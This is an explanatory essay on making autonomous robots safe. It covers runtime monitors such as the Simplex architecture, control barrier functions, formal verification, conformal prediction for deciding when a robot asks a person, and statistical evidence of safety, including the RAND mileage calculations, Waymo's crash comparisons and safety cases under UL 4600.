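An incident commander can forbid a rescue robot to move anything within two metres of a person, but once the robot loses radio contact, something on board has to enforce the rule. The main technical substitute for checking a program in advance is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the robot's actions while it runs and can override them. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, proposes a movement, and the monitor, a much simpler program, determines whether the motors receive it. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor.

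### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved a slow one correct. The system runs the fast program and lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A small verified routine then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

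With a robot, there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check something easier, namely whether a backup controller could still bring the machine to safety after the command. The design has four parts:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It can be as complex as its developers like, because the safety argument does not rely on it.
2. The monitor works out what state the command would lead to, meaning the machine's position, speed and so on.
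3. The switching rule rejects the command if the backup might be unable to recover from that state. Otherwise the command goes through, even if it looks odd.
4. The backup controller takes over after a rejection. It is simple and well understood, and may do no more than stop the machine.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range where the older control laws can keep it stable.

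A designer could instead have three teams write complex controllers and use the output that the majority agree on. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, gives the model Sha used to argue against this. Reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is the complexity of the software and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single team's software is 90.5% reliable. If three teams share the same effort, each version is only 74.1% reliable, and a majority vote reaches 83.3% even if the versions fail independently. A backup with a tenth of the complexity reaches 90.5% with a tenth of the effort. Real software doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the model shows why Sha put the effort into one simple component.

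### Where the switch has to come

The monitor must hand control to the backup well before the machine reaches a dangerous state. As Foo puts it, braking a car just before it hits a wall can't prevent the collision. The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can still succeed. For simple machines, engineers can calculate part of this region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling while the backup is in control. A machine that starts inside the calculated region therefore stays there and settles into a steady state. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rule can only be as good as the description of the recovery region.

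In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the design to two machines with neural networks as their main controllers, a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright and a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. They had equations for the pendulum, so they could calculate a recovery region. They varied the model's parameters by 5%, sampled the region's boundary and found no point from which the backup failed, though they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

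The rover's wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so the researchers set its limits by experiment. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops the rover until a person confirms it may continue. When the main controller drove the rover straight at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second, its top speed, these limits prevented a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between two lidar readings.

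The monitor and backup ran in an isolated part of the computer, without internet access, so that an attacker who took over the neural network could not reach them. They used only lidar, which measures distances more accurately than a camera, and left the camera to the network. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so cautiously sized zones at the sides would have stopped the rover repeatedly. The researchers made those zones smaller because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. Protection at the sides therefore depends on a speed limit inside the network, which is the component the monitor is meant to check.

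A monitor can also respond to uncertainty in its own information. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, applied Simplex to a set of laboratory cars that had been colliding because a camera system sometimes got their locations wrong. The improved system reports a confidence level for each car's location, and a car stops if that level is too low.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

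A Simplex monitor switches between two controllers. A control barrier function can correct the main controller a little at a time. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If d is the distance to the nearest person and the robot should stay at least half a metre away, then:

h = d − 0.5 m

The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a fixed multiple of itself, called the gain. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot approaching a person who stands still may move at a speed v of at most:

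v = 1 × (d − 0.5)

If the person walks towards the robot, their speed uses up part of the allowance, or more than all of it.

| Distance | Person stands still | Person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | The robot may approach at 1.5 m/s | It must back away at 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | It may approach at 0.5 m/s | It must back away at 1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | It may not approach | It must back away at 1.6 m/s |

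A robot that starts 2 metres from a motionless person and always approaches at the maximum permitted speed takes 1.1 seconds to come within 1 metre. It keeps slowing down after that and never gets as close as half a metre. At each control step, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's command, so the robot behaves normally when it is far from people.

This simple version assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Suppose the robot is approaching a person at 1.5 m/s from 2 m away when the person starts walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the robot brakes and then reverses with an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the gap still shrinks to about 8 cm before it grows again. To guarantee a gap of at least half a metre, the engineer has to include the robot's braking in h.

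The robot also has to detect the person. If a toddler is sitting 1 metre away behind a chair and the nearest person the robot has detected is 4 metres away, the rule permits 3.5 m/s in the toddler's direction. The calculation is correct for the measured distance d, but d is the distance to someone else. Measurement errors cause a milder form of the same problem. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 30 centimetres, the robot may come within 20 centimetres of a person while the calculation gives half a metre.

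### The factory's distance rule inside the controller

Speed and separation monitoring under ISO 10218 also limits an arm's speed according to distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to apply it in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. The controller assumes that the person is walking towards the arm at a constant 1.6 m/s and limits the arm's speed so that it can stop in time. With their values (a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 25 cm), the arm may approach at about 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 metres away. The barrier function in the example above requires the robot to retreat here. The factory rule is more permissive partly because its minimum distance is smaller, and partly because it only has to hold until the arm has stopped, after which a person who keeps walking can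 bump into it.

Parma and colleagues replaced the fixed walking speed with the person's measured speed and acceleration. Their h is the smallest predicted distance during an emergency stop, minus the 25 centimetres. They compared the usual rule with two controllers that use this barrier, in simulations of 15,000 seconds each. The arm moved objects from place to place while recorded human movements played beside it.

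| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached | Average pace compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, which only slows or stops the arm | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, with the arm free to dodge | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Barrier, with the arm slowing down and staying near its path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The version that stays near its path completed 19 times as many laps as the usual rule allowed. The version that dodges freely was even faster, but it moved into the operator's working area, where it could hit equipment or confuse the operator.

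The proof behind barrier functions shows that a robot stays in the safe set if it starts there and a permitted command always exists. In a test with a real arm and a camera that tracked 18 points on a person's body, a permitted command did not always exist. At some moments the arm was outside the safe set (h was negative) and still moving towards the person, because the person had approached faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger minimum distance. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is therefore too strong for the arm they tested.

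The software also failed to find a command within its 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the controller repeats its previous command. A single 2-millisecond repeat matters little, but several in a row could be a problem. The researchers ran this part in Python on a desktop processor and give no performance level for it.

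### Proofs about a nuclear-inspection robot

Formal verification means proving that a program has a precisely stated property in every possible run, including untested ones. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used it on a monitor for a rover that inspects nuclear waste stores. The rover plans its routes with ordinary, unverified navigation software. A separate safety program reads the lidar and has one rule, to request a stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small relay program passes the navigation software's speed commands to the motors, but replaces them with zero after a stop request.

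| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whenever the safety program registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped" | Proof by model checking, in which software explores every possible run |
| While a stop request is active, the relay sends only zero speed | Proof for a model of the relay, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker |
| The real relay, written in Python, behaves like the model | Tests |
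| The lidar detects the obstacle | Tests |
| The rover stops before it hits the obstacle | Tests |

The word "eventually" in the proved property sets no deadline, so a rover that stopped after an hour would satisfy it. The safety program also records "stopped" as soon as it sends the command, without checking the wheels. The proofs leave out the speeds and delays that determine whether 5 centimetres is enough. At half a metre per second, a rover covers 5 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds between two readings of a lidar like the one Nesti and colleagues used.

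In the tests, the rover visited three inspection points in a simulated waste store and drove around cones and barrels in a laboratory while the researchers moved some of them. It stopped every time an obstacle came too close, but Benjumea and colleagues do not say how many times this happened. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software. They also warn that stopping beside something hazardous may not be safe. The relay blocks every speed command, including one to reverse, so the rover apparently has to stay there until the obstacle moves.

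In this demonstration, the monitor shared its lidar and computer with the navigation software, so one broken sensor could disable both. The researchers plan to separate the two systems. They think the approach suits places where people can write explicit safety rules, which is often possible in a nuclear plant because its operations are so constrained.

Proofs and tests can also complement each other. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for the arm. They proved some properties beforehand and checked others with monitors while it ran. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Running the physical arm also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

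### When to ask

When a monitor's verdict on an action is uncertain, the robot can ask a person rather than drop the action, but this requires a principled rule for when to ask. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns a model's unreliable confidence into a shortlist of options with a known error rate. Researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied it to robots in 2023 in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. If more than one step makes the shortlist, the robot asks a person. In one of their examples, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter.

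The following numbers are invented. A manufacturer collects 99 situations from kitchens, and a person marks the correct next step in each. The manufacturer takes the probability the model gave each correct step and uses the tenth lowest of these 99 values, say 15%, as the threshold. In a new kitchen, the robot shortlists every step with a probability of at least 15%. If the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal bowl 30%, both are on the list and the robot asks which one to use. If they get 93% and 4%, it heats the plastic bowl without asking.

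If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. The correct step misses the shortlist only if the value is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10%. The correct step is therefore on the shortlist in at least nine out of ten new situations that resemble the calibration cases. This holds even for a poor model, which produces longer shortlists and more questions.

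The guarantee depends on that resemblance. If the manufacturer collected its cases in homes without small children, the 90% does not apply in a home with a toddler. The 90% is also an average across situations. Suppose one situation in ten involves a child. The correct step could be on the shortlist 95% of the time without a child and only 45% of the time with one, and the average would still be 90%. Collecting separate calibration cases for situations with children would help, but only for groups the manufacturer has thought of.

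A manufacturer can choose 99% instead of 90%, but the robot will ask more questions, and remote helpers may already be overloaded. Researchers have since tried to make the questions more useful. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model reason about whether an instruction is ambiguous or unsafe before it makes the shortlist. *Explore until Confident* (2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot has looked around enough to answer a question about a building.

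### Does the monitor have to understand the kitchen?

The rover's monitor needs three distances, and the factory arm's needs the position and movement of a person's body. But a kitchen robot can do harm with slow, gentle movements far from anyone. To veto those movements, a monitor would have to recognise that a white bottle contains bleach or that a cord connects the lamp to the pitcher, which takes nearly as much understanding as the robot has. The monitor would probably be another large learned model, which nobody could verify and which might overlook the same hazards as the robot.

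This is the central objection to runtime monitors for open-ended tasks, and researchers partly concede it. Tsai and colleagues note that most safety filters are designed on the assumption that engineers already know the hazards. They also note that keeping a person safe may depend on distance, force, temperature and the object in the gripper all at once. Control theory works with a list of quantities called a state space, and Sinha and colleagues add that it is extremely hard to define one that includes both the physics of a scene and its meaning.

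Tsai and colleagues distinguish two properties that a protection can lose. Protection validity means the limits the robot enforces still express what has to be protected, given the present situation and what happened earlier. A robot that keeps its arm away from the pitcher while the cord tightens has lost validity. Protection viability means the robot still has a way to stay within those limits. A robot that correctly aims not to spill hot tea on anyone has lost viability if somebody has come so close that it can neither stop nor continue without a spill.

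When validity lapses, the robot can lose its way out. If it notices the cord late, the escape movement it had planned may pull the pitcher too. Validity can also lapse when the wrong person changes a rule. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest's request to fetch something from that room should not reopen it, so Tsai and colleagues want the robot to record who may lift each restriction.

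Recovery regions and barrier functions deal with viability, which is whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The objection is weak here because calculating a braking distance doesn't require common sense.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly says that the backup controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. A kitchen robot's backup, for example, only needs to put down what the robot is holding and move clear, not cook.

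But the monitor still has to detect when the backup should take over, and for semantic hazards that is a question of validity. One response is to separate interpretation from enforcement, so that a large model identifies the hazard and a small, fast program enforces the resulting limit. Tsai and colleagues mention a design in which the small program has its own sensors and receives only limited information from the large model. Trials of CORE on a four-legged robot support this division, since the filter that enforces the limits upheld every correct boundary and all the failures came from interpretation. Engineers can prove properties of the filter, but they still depend on tests for the interpretation.

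Another reply is that a monitor can be useful without understanding the whole scene. Tsai and colleagues propose that it treat an unresolved fact as unknown rather than as safe. To hold the robot back from the lamp, the monitor only has to detect that part of the cord is out of sight. This is easier than predicting how the cord will move, but many things in a kitchen are out of sight. Unless the monitor can identify which of them matter, the robot will spend much of its time looking around and asking questions.

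The monitor can also use a different kind of perception from the robot's. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design from control to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. It argues for mixing methods or sensors because they are less likely to fail in the same way. Lidar can detect an obstacle that a camera misses, but it cannot tell bleach from water.

Tsai and colleagues argue that more capable robots will still need separate protections, because every robot reaches the limit of its abilities at some point and should still be safe when it does. For example, a robot that cannot get the tea to the sofa may still be able to set it down out of a child's reach.

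The objection is therefore strongest for hazards that depend on meaning, and a monitor that covers only the physical ones is still worth having.

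## How much evidence is enough

A monitor can keep a household robot half a metre away from the people it detects, but nobody can prove that the robot will detect a cord around a pitcher's handle. The manufacturer has to assess this kind of behaviour by putting the robot to work and counting what goes wrong. This takes a long time because serious accidents are rare even with a fairly dangerous robot.

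### Adding up parts or counting accidents

In the factory cell, engineers combine the failure rates of the button, the controller and the contactors into one figure for the whole stop function. Manufacturers have tested each type of part separately, and the parts fail in much the same way in any installation.

Nobody can look up failure rates for the parts of a robotaxi's software. How often the software misses a pedestrian depends on the light, the pedestrian's clothes and the parked cars nearby, and each mistake changes what the rest of the software does next. Engineers therefore have to count the failures of the complete system.

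Suppose the system has a small probability F of failing in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). To show with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the test has to be so long that a car with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it without a failure:

e^(−Fn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so a car has to drive 3 million miles without a failure to rule out a rate of one failure per million miles. By the same formula, confirming the calculated failure rate of the factory's emergency stop would take about 408 million hours without a dangerous failure.

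In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, based on human accident rates for 2013.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
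| The rate is no higher than for humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

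A company could shorten the test by accepting less confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level the test would take about 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would pass half the time. One death during the test raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

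The human rate is also uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND gives 1.12 for 2015. It includes crashes involving drunk drivers, which made up 41% of fatal crashes. If a regulator wanted robotaxis to match sober drivers and simply left those crashes out, the benchmark would drop to about 0.64 and the test would take about 466 million miles.

### Three million hours in people's homes

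The formula works for hours as well as miles. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its household robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million operating hours. It needs about 3 million operating hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working 8 hours a day accumulate 2.92 million hours in a year, so the trial takes just over a year. If the owners use them for only two hours a day, it takes about four years.

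That target is not very strict. If a million homes each ran such a robot for 8 hours a day, robots that only just met the target could seriously injure 2,920 people a year. To show a rate a hundred times lower, the manufacturer would need to run about 100,000 robots for a year.

A robot's success rate is easier to measure than its injury rate because mistakes are much more common than injuries, but it doesn't show what share of mistakes seriously hurt someone. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot with a 99% success rate over 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes. In an 8-hour day, that is 12.5 mistakes an hour, or 12.5 million in a million hours. The robot would meet the target only if fewer than one mistake in 12.5 million seriously hurt someone.

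### What a trial without injuries can miss

The formula assumes that the robot stays the same, that conditions in the trial resemble those in later use, and that accidents happen independently of one another. None of these assumptions is reliable for a robot that runs on software in other people's homes.

Manufacturers update the software while the trial is running. If an update could affect any part of the robot's behaviour, the strict approach is to restart the count of hours from zero. With a new version every month, a thousand robots would run each version for about 243,000 hours, which is enough to rule out only rates above one serious injury per 81,000 hours. The manufacturer can reasonably keep the old hours if the update only changed the robot's voice, but it needs evidence that nothing else changed. Waymo's new method of predicting other drivers' intentions caused its cars to drive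 past school buses, which its engineers presumably did not expect.

The trial's result is also an average over all its homes. Suppose 5% of the thousand homes have a child under two. The robots spend about 146,000 hours in those homes during the year, so a trial without injuries rules out only injury rates above one per 49,000 hours there. That limit is 20 times weaker than the one for all homes, even though safety matters most in homes with young children. Adding another condition, such as a space heater in the same room, leaves even fewer hours, and some combinations won't occur at all in a thousand homes.

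Finally, all the robots run the same software, so one fault can cause accidents in many homes at once. A fault might appear once in ten years on average and seriously injure someone in 50 of the thousand homes on the same day. That averages 1.7 injuries per million hours, well above the target. If the injuries happened independently at that rate, the year-long trial would have less than a 1% chance of passing without one. Because they happen together, the chance is about 90%. A thousand robots therefore give much less evidence about shared faults than a thousand separately trained people would.

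### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's record is the best evidence that an autonomous robot can be safe in an open environment. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in six months. The distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical is now within reach, although Waymo drove these miles with paying passengers on board, not before release.

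Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
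| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic data for the same counties. Waymo's researchers restrict these figures to passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For both Waymo and human drivers, they count the vehicles involved in crashes. Counting human crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe, since an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

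The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. An earlier peer-reviewed study had found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Since that earlier study, the distance has grown 38-fold and the reduction has hardly changed, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

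Bias is harder to exclude, because Waymo's own researchers do most of this work and the company supplies the mileage. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 20%, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 79% instead of 82%. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

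Another objection is that the average human driver has an older car without modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and also compared the robotaxis with recent models. They found that the robotaxis had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars. Robotaxis also sometimes drive without passengers, which could lower their injury count. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo points out that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

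*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) relies less on the company because it compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage figures. Its results point in the same direction, but they don't show how often either kind of car crashes.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than average human drivers do on the same city streets. The size of the advantage varies by city and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's total, were only 48% below it.

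### Deaths, freeways and rare failures

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2013, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is also based on only three events. That count could rise, because Waymo lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries and two with less serious ones. Police were still investigating. Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, so a crash like this could add two to the total. Five events instead of three over the same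 distance would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%, which is still large.

The comparison combines all software versions. Waymo defends this as common practice in car safety research, since splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. But a combined figure can hide a bad version. If one version had caused serious crashes at the human rate for 5 million miles, it would have added only about one crash to the total. At the pace of early 2026, a version used for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, they would rule out only death rates more than 16 times the human average.

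Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some kinds of harm. If another driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a third car, Waymo doesn't count the crash, because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison fair but omits part of the robotaxi's effect on traffic. The comparison also omits delays, such as an ambulance held up behind a stalled robotaxi, because they aren't crashes.

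Waymo's record does not contradict California's ban on freeway driving, because the company's comparison covers only surface streets. A car can have a very low average crash rate and still handle one dangerous situation badly.

### Counting injuries from home robots and humanoids

Household robots and humanoids do not seem to have a public record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo's comparison needs a legal duty to report injuries, a measure of how much the robots were used, and a human benchmark. The federal reporting order applies to vehicles, not these robots, and the makers' statement that they know of no serious injuries includes neither a measure of use nor a human benchmark.

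Shipment figures cannot show whether humanoid robots have worked enough hours near people. If 20,000 of the humanoids shipped in 2026 had each worked 150 hours close to people, they would have accumulated the 3 million hours needed for the target above, though those hours would count as evidence only if the makers had learned of every serious injury. But many of these robots perform on stages or generate training data in laboratories, and their hours near the public are unknown.

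The human benchmark would also be difficult to establish. Police record crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive, but nobody counts the hours people spend carrying hot drinks near toddlers. A manufacturer could at least calculate an accident rate for its robots if it recorded their working hours from the start.

### Simulation and staged tests

Simulation lets developers repeat a rare event without waiting for it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 100,000 miles. A developer who simulates 10,000 versions, with different speeds, distances and lighting, covers as many such events as would occur in a billion miles of driving. But the result applies only to this kind of event, and only if the simulated children move like real ones.

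The developer also has to choose which events to simulate. Hodge and colleagues describe a program that runs on a laptop and uses a language model to invent difficult scenes from a description of the robot and its surroundings. A second language model criticises each scene before the simulator runs it. The program then creates variations on the scenes that caused trouble and tries unrelated ones. This helps because an obstacle may be dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places, and people would struggle to write out all the arrangements by hand. But both models work from the developer's description, which may leave out the thing that later causes an accident.

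A simulator can also differ from the real machine in simple ways. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that fails because it was trained on simulated 1080p images and the robot's camera provides only 800 by 600 pixels. Even so, Hodge and colleagues cite research that used a crude simulation to find faults in a robot's navigation software. Failures in simulation are therefore worth investigating, even when passing the same tests would prove little.

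Waymo's researchers used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that robotaxis could prevent many of the deaths that people cause by speeding or drinking. The study does not cover mistakes that human drivers seldom make.

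Staged tests use a real vehicle on a closed track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues combined these tests with simulation at the University of Michigan to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system had 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations.

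Such tests can reject a poor system quickly and without endangering the public. At that crash rate, a thousand miles are enough to reveal the problem. Accepting a good system is harder because the better it is, the longer it takes to see it fail. An outside tester also has to keep some test scenes secret, or developers may tune their software to pass them.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

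A manufacturer ends up with component calculations, track tests, simulations and field data that measure different things, so it cannot simply add them together. It can combine them in a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main claim breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For the household robot, part of it might look like this:

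| Claim | Evidence | Condition on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| The arm cannot press on a person with more than a set force | Force measurements and component failure rates | The arm and gripper stay the same |
| The robot keeps hot drinks away from small children | Staged tests with child-sized dummies, and simulated kitchens | The tests resemble real homes |
| It causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours | A year in a thousand homes | Software, homes and use stay similar |
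| An update does not undo any of this | The same tests on the new version | The tests cover whatever the update changed |

The last column is as important as the evidence, because it shows when a claim needs checking again. If the manufacturer sells the robot to care homes, for instance, the third claim no longer has support, but the first still does.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many subjects the case has to address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of pedestrians. It does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark, so the manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, and the assessor has to decide whether the argument holds.

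This flexibility suits robots as different as a taxi and a kitchen helper, but it also means that a well-written safety case can be wrong. A case for Cruise's robotaxi might have cited many successful tests to show that the car moves out of traffic after a minor collision, and still have overlooked the possibility that a person was under the car. An assessor can check the evidence for every claim in the document more easily than notice that a claim is missing.

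Waymo likewise says that it decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, based on its safety case and internal tests rather than its crash record. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its method of deciding was sound. The good average supports the method overall, but the repeated entries into closed lanes count against the part that deals with roadworks.

### Evidence that arrives after release

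No trial can establish beforehand that a robot is safe enough, so some of the evidence has to come from its first years of use. People bear some risk while that evidence is incomplete, and a larger release increases the risk. Suppose a robot causes one serious injury per 10,000 hours of use, far more than its maker believes, and the problem takes a month to become clear. Working 8 hours a day, 100 robots would seriously injure two or three people in that month, while 10,000 robots would injure about 240.

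Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects for this reason, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also want regulators to schedule reviews from the start and change the requirements as evidence comes in.

The maker can gather evidence before anyone is injured. UL 4600 calls for measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold, and these can include events that come before an accident. If the maker of the tea-carrying robot estimates that one spilled hot drink in 500 seriously injures someone, spills have to stay below one in 2,000 hours to meet the target of one injury per million hours. Showing that takes about 6,000 hours without a spill, which a thousand robots complete in less than a day. The estimate of one in 500 is the weak point. If the true share is one in 50, the robot could pass this test and still injure ten times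 as many people as the target allows.

Monitoring also has to test whether repairs worked and cover the whole service, including the people who help the robot. A count of software failures alone would have missed an incident in Austin after the recall, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

Someone also has to act on the results. If a company waits until after an incident to decide whether the incident is serious enough to stop the service, it has a commercial reason to keep running. It can reduce this problem by stating in advance what it will do. For example, it could say that if its cars enter a closed lane a second time after a software fix, it will take them all off freeways until outsiders have checked the next fix.
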